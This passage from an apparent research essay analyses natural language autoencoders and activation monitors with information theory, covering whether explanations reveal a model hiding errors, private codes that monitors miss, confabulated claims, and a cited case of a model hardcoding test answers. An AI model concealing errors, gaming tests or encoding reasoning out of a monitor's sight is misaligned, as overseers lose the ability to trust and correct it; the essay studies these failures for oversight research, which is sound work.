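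The method is hard to apply in practice because it requires the joint distribution of h and Y, which Tishby and colleagues assume is available. For a question such as whether a model is hiding an error, estimating that distribution takes many activations with known answers, which a linear probe also needs. A text compressed for one safety question may also be useless for another. NLAs avoid both problems by training on reconstruction, but their texts then favor the information that most reduces squared error.

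### Information that leaves the average unchanged

Squared error has another weakness, unrelated to small variances. Many activations could usually have led to the same explanation, and the reconstructor has to return one vector for all of them. Under squared error, its best choice is based on their mean. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, showed that squared error therefore doesn't reward the verbalizer for adding information that leaves the mean unchanged.

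Their derivation is short. For an activation h and a reconstruction u, both of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2h·u. Let μ be the mean of all the activations compatible with the text. The average loss is then 2 − 2μ·u, which is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ:

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-u\rVert^2 \mid Z\big] = 2-2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

Only the length of μ remains. How the compatible activations spread out around their mean makes no further difference.

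Lek and colleagues illustrate this with activations that are equally likely to point up, down, left or right on a flat surface. The text "horizontal" rules out up and down, which gives one bit of information. But left and right are opposites, so their mean is zero, the same as the mean of all four directions. The same formula gives the loss for two other possible texts.

| Text | Directions still possible | Information | Smallest average loss |
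|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right, left, up, down | 0 bits | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | 1 bit | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | 1 bit | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | 2 bits | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each exclude half the possibilities, but only "right or up" earns any reward. If right stood for a model's belief that it was being tested and left for its belief that it wasn't, "horizontal" would mean that the model had formed one belief or the other. An overseer might well want to know that, but including it would not increase the reward of a verbalizer trained on squared error.

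A reward based on the whole distribution of compatible activations would credit "horizontal" with about one bit. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs with such a reward and called the method Flow-NLA. Their proof concerns an ideal reconstructor and means that match exactly. Exact cancellation is probably rare among thousands of dimensions, and most additions to a text will move the mean at least a little. A milder version of the problem is likely to be more common, in which the reward depends on how far the mean moves even though that can be a poor guide to how much the reader has learned.

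### Where explanations depart from the theory

The problem of equal means doesn't arise in the reverse water-filling example because, for Gaussian sources, every description from the best code leaves the same spread of possibilities, and only their mean changes. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and a rough calculation shows that the simplest Gaussian model overestimates the bits needed to describe them. If the variance of a Qwen2.5-7B activation were spread evenly over 3,584 independent Gaussian components, an FVE of 0.75 would take one bit per component, or 3,584 bits. Lek and colleagues trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to an FVE of about 0.75, but at the 3.7 bits per token that Zhong and colleagues measured in short stories, even a 500-token explanation would carry only about 1,850 bits.

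Unless explanations are far denser than stories, the even Gaussian model must be wrong. Most of the variance may lie along a few directions, or the values may follow a distribution that takes fewer bits to describe than a Gaussian. Shannon showed that a Gaussian source takes the most bits to describe among all sources with the same variance, so the Gaussian formula is an upper limit on the bits needed. For a single quantity and a small enough permitted error, another distribution can reduce that number by at most its KL divergence from a Gaussian, according to *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems*. The strict ranking by variance holds only for Gaussian sources.

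The toy example doesn't depend much on the bell curve. If the concealment component were always either +0.5 or −0.5, its variance would still be 0.25, and one bit would remove its error completely. But using that bit for the topic or the tone would reduce the total error more, until the errors there had fallen to about the same level.

English is also an inefficient code compared with the one in Shannon's proof. There, the sender and receiver share an enormous list of possible reconstructions, chosen at random, and the message is just a number that picks out one of them. A human couldn't read such a message, whereas an explanation has to be grammatical and stay close to the style of the warm start, and both requirements use up tokens. Shannon's codes also reach the theoretical limit only by encoding long sequences together. Encoding one Gaussian number on its own with one bit leaves 36% of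 the error, while the theoretical minimum is 25%. This may matter less for activations, since a single text describes thousands of components at once.

Random variation in wording also takes up space in a short text. The verbalizer samples its words, so its texts about the same activation differ in ways that carry no information about h. The rate I(h;Z) does not count this variation, although a person still has to read it. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) proposes a version of the information bottleneck method that penalizes it, by replacing I(h;Z) with the entropy of the text, H(Z).

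Verbalizers aren't ideal encoders. One may mention a weak signal because the warm start made such remarks common, or miss a strong one because it never found words that the reconstructor could use. R(D) still limits how accurate any reconstruction from a text can be, but we can't use it to predict whether a given explanation will mention a particular fact. We can't infer this from a high FVE either, even with a perfect encoder, as the toy example shows.

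Finally, the basic theory assumes that the receiver knows nothing except the message, whereas an overseer usually has the transcript as well. *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* also covers receivers with related information, W. For Gaussian variables the variance in the formula becomes the variance that remains once W is known:

$$R(D) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h\mid W)}{D}$$

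Suppose that reading the transcript let an overseer predict the topic and tone components with a squared error of only 0.0625 each, but revealed nothing about concealment. Concealment would then have the largest remaining variance, so a one-bit code should use the whole bit on it. In the Gaussian case, the encoder could do this without seeing the transcript. NLA training doesn't favor this allocation because the reconstructor reads the explanation without the transcript, so the verbalizer is rewarded partly for describing a topic that the overseer can already see.

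## What a monitor can learn from the text, the activation and the transcript

Rate-distortion theory limits how well a text can reproduce an activation. A different result limits how much of the activation's information about the safety question, Y, the explanation can keep.

### Information lost on the way to the text

Entropy, H(Y), measures in bits how uncertain someone is about Y. The mutual information between Y and an explanation Z is the average drop in that uncertainty from reading Z:

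$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z)$$

An NLA's verbalizer sees one activation and nothing else about the conversation or the model. As Denamganaï points out, its random choice of words is also unrelated to everything outside the activation. Anything the explanation reveals about Y must therefore have come through h, which gives the chain

$$Y \to h \to Z$$

The arrows mean that someone who already knows h learns nothing more about Y from Z, so I(Y;Z|h) = 0. They don't imply that Y causes h.

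There are two ways to add up the information that h and Z together provide about Y, depending on which comes first:

$$I(Y;h,Z) = I(Y;h) + I(Y;Z\mid h) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;h\mid Z)$$

Since I(Y;Z|h) is zero, it follows that

$$I(Y;h\mid Z) = I(Y;h) - I(Y;Z)$$

The left side is the residual information, which is what the activation would still reveal about the safety question to someone who had read the explanation. It can't be negative, so I(Y;Z) is never larger than I(Y;h), a result known as the data-processing inequality. Asking another model to expand the explanation into a longer report doesn't avoid this limit, because the report is derived only from the explanation.

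Suppose a model hides an error in half of its conversations, and the activation indicates with 90% accuracy whether it has done so. The explanation matches the activation 75% of the time and reverses it otherwise. Someone who reads only the explanation is right 70% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. The activation carries 0.531 bits about the hidden error and the explanation carries 0.119, so the residual information is 0.412 bits. The explanation loses more than three quarters of the information, although accuracy falls by only 20 percentage points.

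The subtraction fails if the text contains information about Y from a source other than the activation. If an investigator reads a transcript, becomes suspicious and asks an activation oracle whether the model is hiding an error, the question already reflects what the investigator learned from the transcript. A residual of zero also applies only to that one activation, and deeper layers draw on activations at earlier tokens too.

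### From bits to accuracy

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out how much accuracy a given amount of information can buy. They compared two ideal monitors, which always choose the most probable answer given their evidence. One reads the prompt, X, and the model's written reasoning, Z_T. The other also reads the activations, Z_L, and its advantage in accuracy is at most

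$$\mathrm{Acc}_{T,L} - \mathrm{Acc}_{T} \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z_L\mid X,Z_T)}$$

Information here is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the activations add 0.02 nats, the formula allows an advantage of up to √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

The proof starts from the fact that an ideal monitor picks the most probable answer, so its chance of being right is that answer's probability. Reading the activations changes the monitor's probabilities, and the highest probability can't rise by more than the total change across all the answers. Pinsker's inequality limits that total to the square root of twice the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old. Averaged over conversations, this divergence is the mutual information in the formula.

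The bound can be tightened because probabilities add up to one. Whatever one answer gains, the others lose, so a single answer can account for at most half of the total change. This reduces the limit to √(I/2), so 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers comes very close to this limit, since 0.02 nats can raise accuracy from 50% to about 60%.

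The same argument applies to explanations. An ideal reader of the activation beats an ideal reader of the explanation by at most √(I(Y;h|Z)/2). In the example above, the residual is 0.412 bits, or 0.286 nats, so the bound is 38 points. The actual gap was 20 points.

Anwar and colleagues define Y as a property of the model's output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. They are unsure whether their framework extends to properties of the model's computation, such as whether the model is aware of its situation. But the proof of this bound doesn't require Y to be a property of the output, so the bound also holds for properties of the computation.

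Fano's inequality gives the least information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy, α. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$I \ge H(Y) + \alpha\log_2\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha)$$

Anwar and colleagues calculated this minimum for a question on which the prompt leaves both answers equally likely.

| Accuracy | Least information needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.119 bits |
| 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 99% | 0.919 bits |

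When a question has two equally likely answers, raising a monitor's accuracy from 90% to 99% takes nearly as much information as raising it from 70% to 90%. Fano's inequality, which gives the minimum information needed for a given accuracy, holds for any kind of evidence and any number of answers, as Xie shows in lecture notes for a Duke University course. For example, a monitor needs at least 2.25 bits to pick the right one of eight equally likely hidden goals 90% of the time.

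These numbers can mislead when the behavior is rare. If a model hides an error in 1% of its conversations, the total uncertainty about Y is only 0.08 bits, so a residual as small as 0.08 bits would mean that the explanation had lost everything the activation could reveal about Y. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare behavior. An explanation might raise the probability of a hidden error from 1% to 30%, which would be a good reason to check the conversation, but the ideal monitor's best guess would still be "no" and its accuracy wouldn't change.

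### What the transcript already settles

Many facts about a conversation are plain from the transcript, such as whether the user is asking about trademark law. Denamganaï's Proposition 3.7 covers any Y that the transcript settles by the token where the activation was taken. With T for the transcript up to that token,

$$I(Y;Z\mid T) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;h)\le I(Y;T) = H(Y)$$

An ideal reader of the transcript has no uncertainty about Y left for an explanation to reduce. Someone without the transcript learns no more about Y from the explanation than from the activation, and would learn at least as much from the transcript as from either. Denamganaï assumes that the model's weights are independent of the conversation, but the result holds without this assumption, because no evidence can remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with.

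Testing whether explanations identify the topic of a conversation can show how much of the transcript's information they preserve, but it can't show that they are better than the transcript. To show that, a test has to involve a processing-level fact, meaning something about what the model computes, plans or intends that can't be determined from the transcript.

Even for processing-level facts, it isn't obvious that activations add anything. The weights and the transcript together determine every activation. The activations in turn reveal the transcript, because the first layer works from a vector for each token. If H stands for all the activations up to a given token and θ for the weights, then

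$$I(Y;H\mid\theta) = I(Y;T\mid\theta)$$

An ideal monitor that knew the weights could calculate the activations from the transcript, so it would learn nothing new by reading them. Denamganaï concludes that activations can add information only for a monitor that doesn't know the weights, because the activations contain clues about the weights. If two models produce the same transcript, but fine-tuning has taught one of them to hide errors, such a monitor might be able to tell them apart by their activations.

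This argument doesn't show that activations are useless to developers, who have the weights but, unlike an ideal monitor, can't do every possible calculation on them. In Denamganaï's hint experiment, the weights and the prompt were enough to establish whether the hint had caused the answer, because he knew which calculation to do and could run the model again without the hint. Nobody knows of a calculation on the weights that reveals whether a model is hiding an error.

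### Readers with limited ability

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, redefined information for readers who can't do every calculation. Their definition starts with a set of prediction rules, 𝒱, that a particular reader is able to use. Each rule f takes a piece of evidence, x, and gives a probability for each possible answer. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best rule in the set:

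$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](Y)\big]$$

X is now any evidence, such as an activation or an explanation. The usable information is the amount by which the evidence reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The symbol ∅ means that the reader has no evidence. The reader may always ignore the evidence, so usable information is never negative. If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

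Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the original in Shannon's sense, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, and the data-processing inequality fails for this reader. The total information hasn't increased, because processing can only make existing information easier to use, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out.

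A verbalizer could do something similar for an activation. Suppose two of the activation's components are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the model is hiding an error exactly when their signs match. Together, the two components carry a full bit about Y. A standard linear probe, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, gets no usable information from them. Any weights that raise the probability of a hidden error when both components are +1 lower it when both are −1, so the probe's best output is always 50%. A verbalizer is a full language model and could compare the signs. If it wrote "hiding an error" whenever they matched, a weighted sum over the words of the explanation would recover the whole bit.

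Written reasoning can have the same advantage over a model's output. In one coding experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a model passed two tests by writing code that recognized their inputs and returned the expected answers. A monitor could have worked this out from the code, but the model had already written in its reasoning that "we can hardcode the results".

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared text and activations as evidence for monitors. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to rely on hints in its prompts, then trained monitors to detect when a hint had changed the model's answer. In most settings, the best monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer. But on math problems, a language model that read the written reasoning mostly did better than a probe on the activations at the reasoning tokens.

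The math reasoning often revealed the hint's influence, because an answer changed by the hint contradicted the last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On commonsense questions, where the model could find plausible reasons for almost any answer, mismatches were less common and probes had a slight advantage. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using text, because a fine-tuned language model is also far more capable than a probe.

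### Measuring information for a particular reader

Shannon's mutual information is very hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of dimensions. Usable information is easier to estimate, because researchers can train a reader on labelled examples and compare its average surprise with and without the evidence. Xu and colleagues proved that the error of this estimate typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, as long as the set of rules isn't too complex. Lek and colleagues used a related score, also in nats, to test how well a language model could answer questions from explanations alone.

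In such a measurement, a reader's success shows that the information is present, but its failure doesn't show that the information is missing. The information may be there in a form the reader can't use, which can happen when a representation encodes a variable in a highly nonlinear way, according to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026). So when a probe on the activation beats a monitor that reads the explanation, the difference between their scores doesn't measure the residual information.

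For limited readers, the subtraction that defined residual information can even give a negative number. In the example with matching signs, the probe gets zero bits from the activation and one bit from the text, so subtracting gives −1. A better measure compares the same reader with and without the activation when it has the explanation in both cases:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Y\mid Z) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h,Z)$$

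In that example the result is zero, as it should be, because the explanation has already settled the question.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is closely related to usable information. Xu and colleagues show that usable information is the variance explained when the reader is linear and assumes errors of a fixed size. An NLA's FVE similarly measures how much the explanation helps the reconstructor predict h. But an overseer is a different reader and wants to predict Y rather than h.

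### Misreading the text and misjudging it

Anwar and colleagues divide the errors of a practical monitor of written reasoning into two parts. They treat the monitor as first predicting what the model will output, O, and then judging whether that output has the property in question. Its prediction, q, approximates the model's true probabilities, π, and its judgment, v, approximates the correct judgment, g. If ε is the average KL divergence between the ideal monitor's probabilities for Y and the practical monitor's, the practical monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε), and

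$$\varepsilon \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(O\mid X,Z_T)\,\Vert\,q(O\mid X,Z_T)\big)}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g(Y\mid X,O)\,\Vert\,v(Y\mid X,O)\big)}_{\text{elicitation error}}$$

The information gap is large when the monitor can't predict from the reasoning what the model will do, for example because the model reasons in a hidden code. Training the monitor on the model's own reasoning and outputs can narrow this gap, and using the monitored model as its own monitor removes it. Elicitation error remains even if the monitor predicts the output perfectly. A monitor may accept a misleading justification, obey an instruction planted in the text, or work from a vague definition of the behavior it should detect. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models have little ability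 to reason in a hidden code.

Monitors that read explanations can fail in much the same ways. A monitor would have misread the explanation of the rabbit couplet if it had taken it literally and concluded that the poem had already mentioned a rabbit. This corresponds to an information gap. With the rigged tool, a monitor would have made an elicitation error if it had noticed the references to deception but hadn't counted the model's failure to mention the conflict as hiding an error.

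An information gap can remain even when the monitor is the same model as the one being monitored, because the verbalizer wrote the text. Practice reading that verbalizer's explanations might help a monitor misread fewer of them, and a clearer definition of hiding an error might prevent some misjudgments. Neither would help with a fact that the explanation leaves out. If the transcript doesn't reveal that fact either, the monitor needs another explanation or the activation itself.

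## Why accurate reconstruction does not make an explanation true

An explanation can contain plenty of information about an activation and still mislead the person who reads it. The reconstructor used to score it only has to learn which texts go with which activations, and the words don't need their ordinary meanings for that. A false sentence can work as well as a true one, as long as the verbalizer uses it consistently.

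### Swapping the words without changing the score

Denamganaï turns this into a short proof. Take a trained NLA and choose a rule, σ, that exchanges explanations for one another without ever merging two into one. The verbalizer applies the rule to each text it writes, and the reconstructor reverses the rule before it does anything else. The two changes cancel:

$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV}$$

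The symbol ∘ means that the operation on its right comes first. Every activation still leads to the same reconstruction, so FVE and any other score that depends only on the reconstructions do not change.

Suppose each of an NLA's explanations is a single word, "hiding" when the model is hiding an error and "reporting" when it is reporting one. The rule swaps the two words.

| What the model is doing | Original explanation | Explanation after the swap | Word the reconstructor uses after undoing the swap |
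|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding an error | "hiding" | "reporting" | "hiding" |
| Reporting an error | "reporting" | "hiding" | "reporting" |

A person who reads the new explanations literally is wrong every time, even though the reconstructions haven't changed. Denamganaï's next proposition is that reading the swapped texts with an ordinary dictionary gives the same results as reading the original texts with a swapped dictionary. A monitor's success therefore depends on whether it understands words the way the verbalizer uses them, and no reconstruction score measures that. If the rule scrambled all possible texts at random, the monitor would do no better than with an explanation of an unrelated activation.

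The proof doesn't show that real NLAs develop such codes. Among trained NLAs, better reconstruction might still go along with more readable explanations. The KL penalty also discourages such codes because it depends on the explanation's wording.

The protection from the penalty depends on what the verbalizer had learned by the end of the warm start. Suppose that, for an activation from a model hiding an error, the warm-started verbalizer gives "hiding" a probability of 95% and "reporting" 1%. Always writing "reporting" then adds ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence, while always writing "hiding" adds only 0.05. But if the warm-started verbalizer gives each word 50%, either choice adds 0.69 nats, and the penalty does nothing to favor the true word. What the reconstructor has learned about English may favor it, but the reward doesn't require this. Claude wrote the warm-start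 summaries from passages of text, so the verbalizer probably starts out much better at describing topics than hidden errors.

### Looking for a private code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their NLAs had developed a code that human readers would miss. They rewrote explanations in ways that should preserve the meaning, gave the rewrites to the reconstructor, and measured the change in FVE. If the verbalizer had encoded information in the exact wording or the order of points, rewriting should have destroyed it. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow as training went on.

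Two other rewrites lowered FVE much more. One removed contradictions from the explanation, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. Both also removed content, so the drop isn't clear evidence of a code.

Tests such as translating the explanation can't detect a code in which whole claims stand for other information. In its explanation of the rabbit couplet, the verbalizer invented a line about a white jacket. A French translation would still mention the white jacket, so if the reconstructor had learned to associate white jackets with light verse, it would probably reconstruct the internal state nearly as accurately from the translation as from the original.

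A reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer provides a better test, because it could not have learned patterns specific to the verbalizer and its original reconstructor. Denamganaï gave a reconstructor an explanation and several short accounts of the conversation, only one of them true, and ranked the accounts by how close their vectors were to the explanation's vector. He did this with both the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and one from a different model's NLA. He then measured how much the explanation helped, as a percentage of the largest possible improvement.

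For Qwen2.5-7B, the partner had no advantage (−0.3 points, 95% interval −7.4 to 6.8). For Gemma-3-12B, the partner did 12.2 points better, which suggests that the Gemma pair shares some habits an outsider can't decode. But when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, the partner did 18 points worse than the outsider, and he has no explanation for the reversal. Both NLAs were poor at separating true accounts from false ones whichever reconstructor he used, so private habits can't be the main cause.

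Denamganaï also describes work by Audrey Anurin, who found that one model's reconstructor can use explanations written for another model, but with a drop in performance equivalent to losing roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may therefore be specific to a verbalizer and reconstructor trained together, although a difference between the two models could cause the same drop. Given this evidence, the explanations seem unlikely to be entirely in a private code. But a reconstructor from another NLA can still share habits with the verbalizer if both NLAs learned from summaries written in the same style.

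### Starting from false descriptions

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested whether reconstruction training needs true explanations. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code, changing only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start. For one NLA, they told Claude to identify the most important features of each passage and then write related but entirely false statements. Given an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile craft, Claude traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. It correctly named the passage's last word, "wheat", as it nearly always did despite the instructions.

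At the end of training, Zhang and Turner ran both NLAs on 1,000 new passages. They had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and score each claim against the passage, with partial credit for those that were partly right.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
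| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false descriptions came to reconstruct almost as well as the ordinary NLA, while its claims stayed almost entirely false. Similar reconstruction scores can therefore accompany very different rates of true claims, although, as Denamganaï points out, the two NLAs are not exact relabellings of each other. The ordinary NLA lost nearly two thirds of its plausible claims during training, even as its reconstructions improved.

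The same researchers ran two other tests, which the NLAs passed. In one, every warm-start description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and the verbalizer learned to add it to every explanation. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, or about 12% of the run. In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, using devices such as comparisons with its merchant fleets. These references were harder to separate from the useful content, but the share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end of the run, 2 out of 1,000 explanations mentioned Carthage, including one about Carthage College.

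These results differ because only some false text can help the reconstructor. A sentence that is the same in every explanation carries no information about the activation and uses up some of the 150 tokens allowed, so training favors removing it. A false claim about Portuguese fishing villages appears with some passages and not with others, so the reconstructor can learn what it indicates about the activation.

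Zhang and Turner suggest another reason why the false claims affected reconstruction so little. The final paragraph of an explanation, which concerns the last token, accounts for most of the reconstruction, and Claude kept getting this part right. When they trained an NLA with only that final paragraph in the warm start, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the other claims could therefore be false with little effect on the score. Both reasons may be correct, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. It also covers only one fairly small model.

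### How often the claims are false

The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 does considerably better, though its reconstructions are no more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model check the NLA's claims against the source passages. The passages supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real collection, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the passage's subject.

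Lek and colleagues checked the NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. They counted a claim as confabulated if the source passage contradicted it or didn't support it. They also gave each explanation, without the passage, to another language model and asked it to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates.

| Released NLA | Confabulated claims | Correct continuation chosen |
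|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

An explanation can evidently be very useful for recognizing a passage even when more than three quarters of its claims are unsupported. An example from Lek and colleagues suggests how. The source passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was giving someone's real name, but offered three wrong ones: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three surnames have a double "l", and two of them end much like "Grizzell". These similarities might well help a reconstructor, even though the names would mislead a human reader.

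Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training in their Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, the rate rose by up to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the measure. They report correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between FVE and an index on which higher scores mean worse explanations. Half of that index counts writing defects, however, so these aren't correlations with confabulation alone. Any two quantities that rise steadily through a training run will also correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other.

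Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked claims that were verifiably false, whereas Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the passage neither supported nor contradicted. The models differ too. Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA, which also became less accurate as it trained, was for Qwen2.5-7B, and the two largest open models in the table above have the lowest rates. Larger models may be less prone to the problem, but nobody has trained NLAs for models of different sizes under matched conditions. None of these studies showed a clear fall in confabulation as reconstruction improved for an NLA with an ordinary warm start.

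### Deleting one claim at a time

There is some evidence that reconstruction accuracy depends on whether the claims in an explanation are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. If this held reliably, an overseer could check a claim by removing it and seeing whether the reconstruction got worse. But the pattern was noisy in individual cases, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

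In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue instead that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the content of the activation, and that true claims usually do better because they tend to be closest. This would explain why related false claims matter more than unrelated ones, since a test of truth alone would treat them the same. It also fits the flat confabulation rate, because training with a reward that favored true claims over false ones should have made false claims rarer.

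*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a similar test, which changes a claim instead of deleting it and measures how much the reconstruction score drops. A large drop shows that the reconstruction depends on the claim's wording, but the claim may still be false. For example, replacing the invented surname "Gellell" with "Smith" might well make the reconstruction worse, and an auditor who took the drop as confirmation would wrongly conclude that the passage contained the name Gellell.

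### Identifying a state and describing it

The claims so far have all been about the input text, which an overseer can usually check. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction does not support claims about what the model is doing with that text, because a sentence can identify an activation without correctly describing its role.

An explanation might make two claims, first that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case deleting the second wouldn't change the score. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words moved the reconstructed vector. Even if the original second claim improves the reconstruction, the reward depends on where it moves the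 vector, not on whether the model is in fact softening bad news.

Their example of a proper test is an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, in which researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers believed that the model first worked out "Texas" and then used it to reach "Austin". They replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This tested their claim about the feature's role because the result could have contradicted it. A reconstruction score can't test such a claim. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so they would get the same score if the reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas from each. But only the first phrase helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

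This objection still applies to the rabbit experiment, in which changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation changed the model's rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word picked out something the model was using, but they point out that the evidence came from steering the model and watching what it wrote. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a text that identified the same activation but was wrong about its purpose.

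Chalnev reached a similar view from the results of his own version of the method. According to Denamganaï, Chalnev's explanations could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the explanations were good. Simple linear probes classified the same activations more accurately than his explanations did.

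### Reading for themes and repeated claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat explanations as hypotheses to confirm by other methods, and don't take accurate reconstruction as proof that they are true. They advise reading explanations for themes, which the figures for Opus 4.6 support. They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

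Trusting claims that recur across explanations is sensible for claims about the text, but less clearly so for claims about the model's goals or beliefs. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so ten explanations that agree are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Just after the warm start in the first Carthage test, every explanation at every token included a call for the city's destruction. Judged by repetition, this would have been the best-supported claim. Training removed it because it never varied, but a mistaken theme that appeared only with certain kinds of conversation could help the reconstructor and might therefore survive.

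Šekrst and Geld add that the advice works best in cases where overseers have the least need for it. Researchers can confirm a planned rhyme by steering the model or trace an odd habit to its source in the training data. For a hidden objective in a production model, nobody has a known answer to compare with the explanation, so an overseer may have only the theme.

Camila Blank and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion from WorkspaceBench, their set of tests for methods that turn activations into text. Denamganaï reports that they found at least one claim contradicted by the surrounding text in nearly every NLA explanation they examined. They reasoned that if most of the claims they could check were false, they should have little confidence in the ones they couldn't check. That is a reasonable starting point, although the error rate for the claims they couldn't check could be higher or lower.

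Šekrst and Geld propose a way to check at least some claims about a model's processing. An auditor edits the claim in the explanation, then runs the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructed vectors and see whether its behavior changes as it should if the claim is true. This extends the rabbit experiment to other claims. Success would show that the activation affects the behavior, but it might not settle whether "belief", "plan" or "instruction" is the right word for it.

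### When more training makes explanations less useful

Better reconstruction might still make explanations more useful to an auditor overall, even if individual claims are unreliable. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, explanations from three Claude NLAs became more informative as FVE rose, although some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on one set of classification questions went from 83% to 86%.

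In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, covering four versions of the method, for 500 rounds each. Every score they tracked improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the explanations kept getting better at revealing a word a model had learned to conceal and at naming a concept the researchers had inserted into the activations. But two other scores fell while the reconstruction reward was still rising.

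In one of these tests, Qwen3-8B had to date a piece of prose to one of three periods between 1700 and 1920. It was usually better at this when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the prose itself, so the explanations provided information the model couldn't readily state. In the other test, the model had to answer a math problem without writing out any steps. A judge then looked for a plausible technique in the explanation, such as Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The judge couldn't confirm that the model had used the technique, so this score is a rougher measure.

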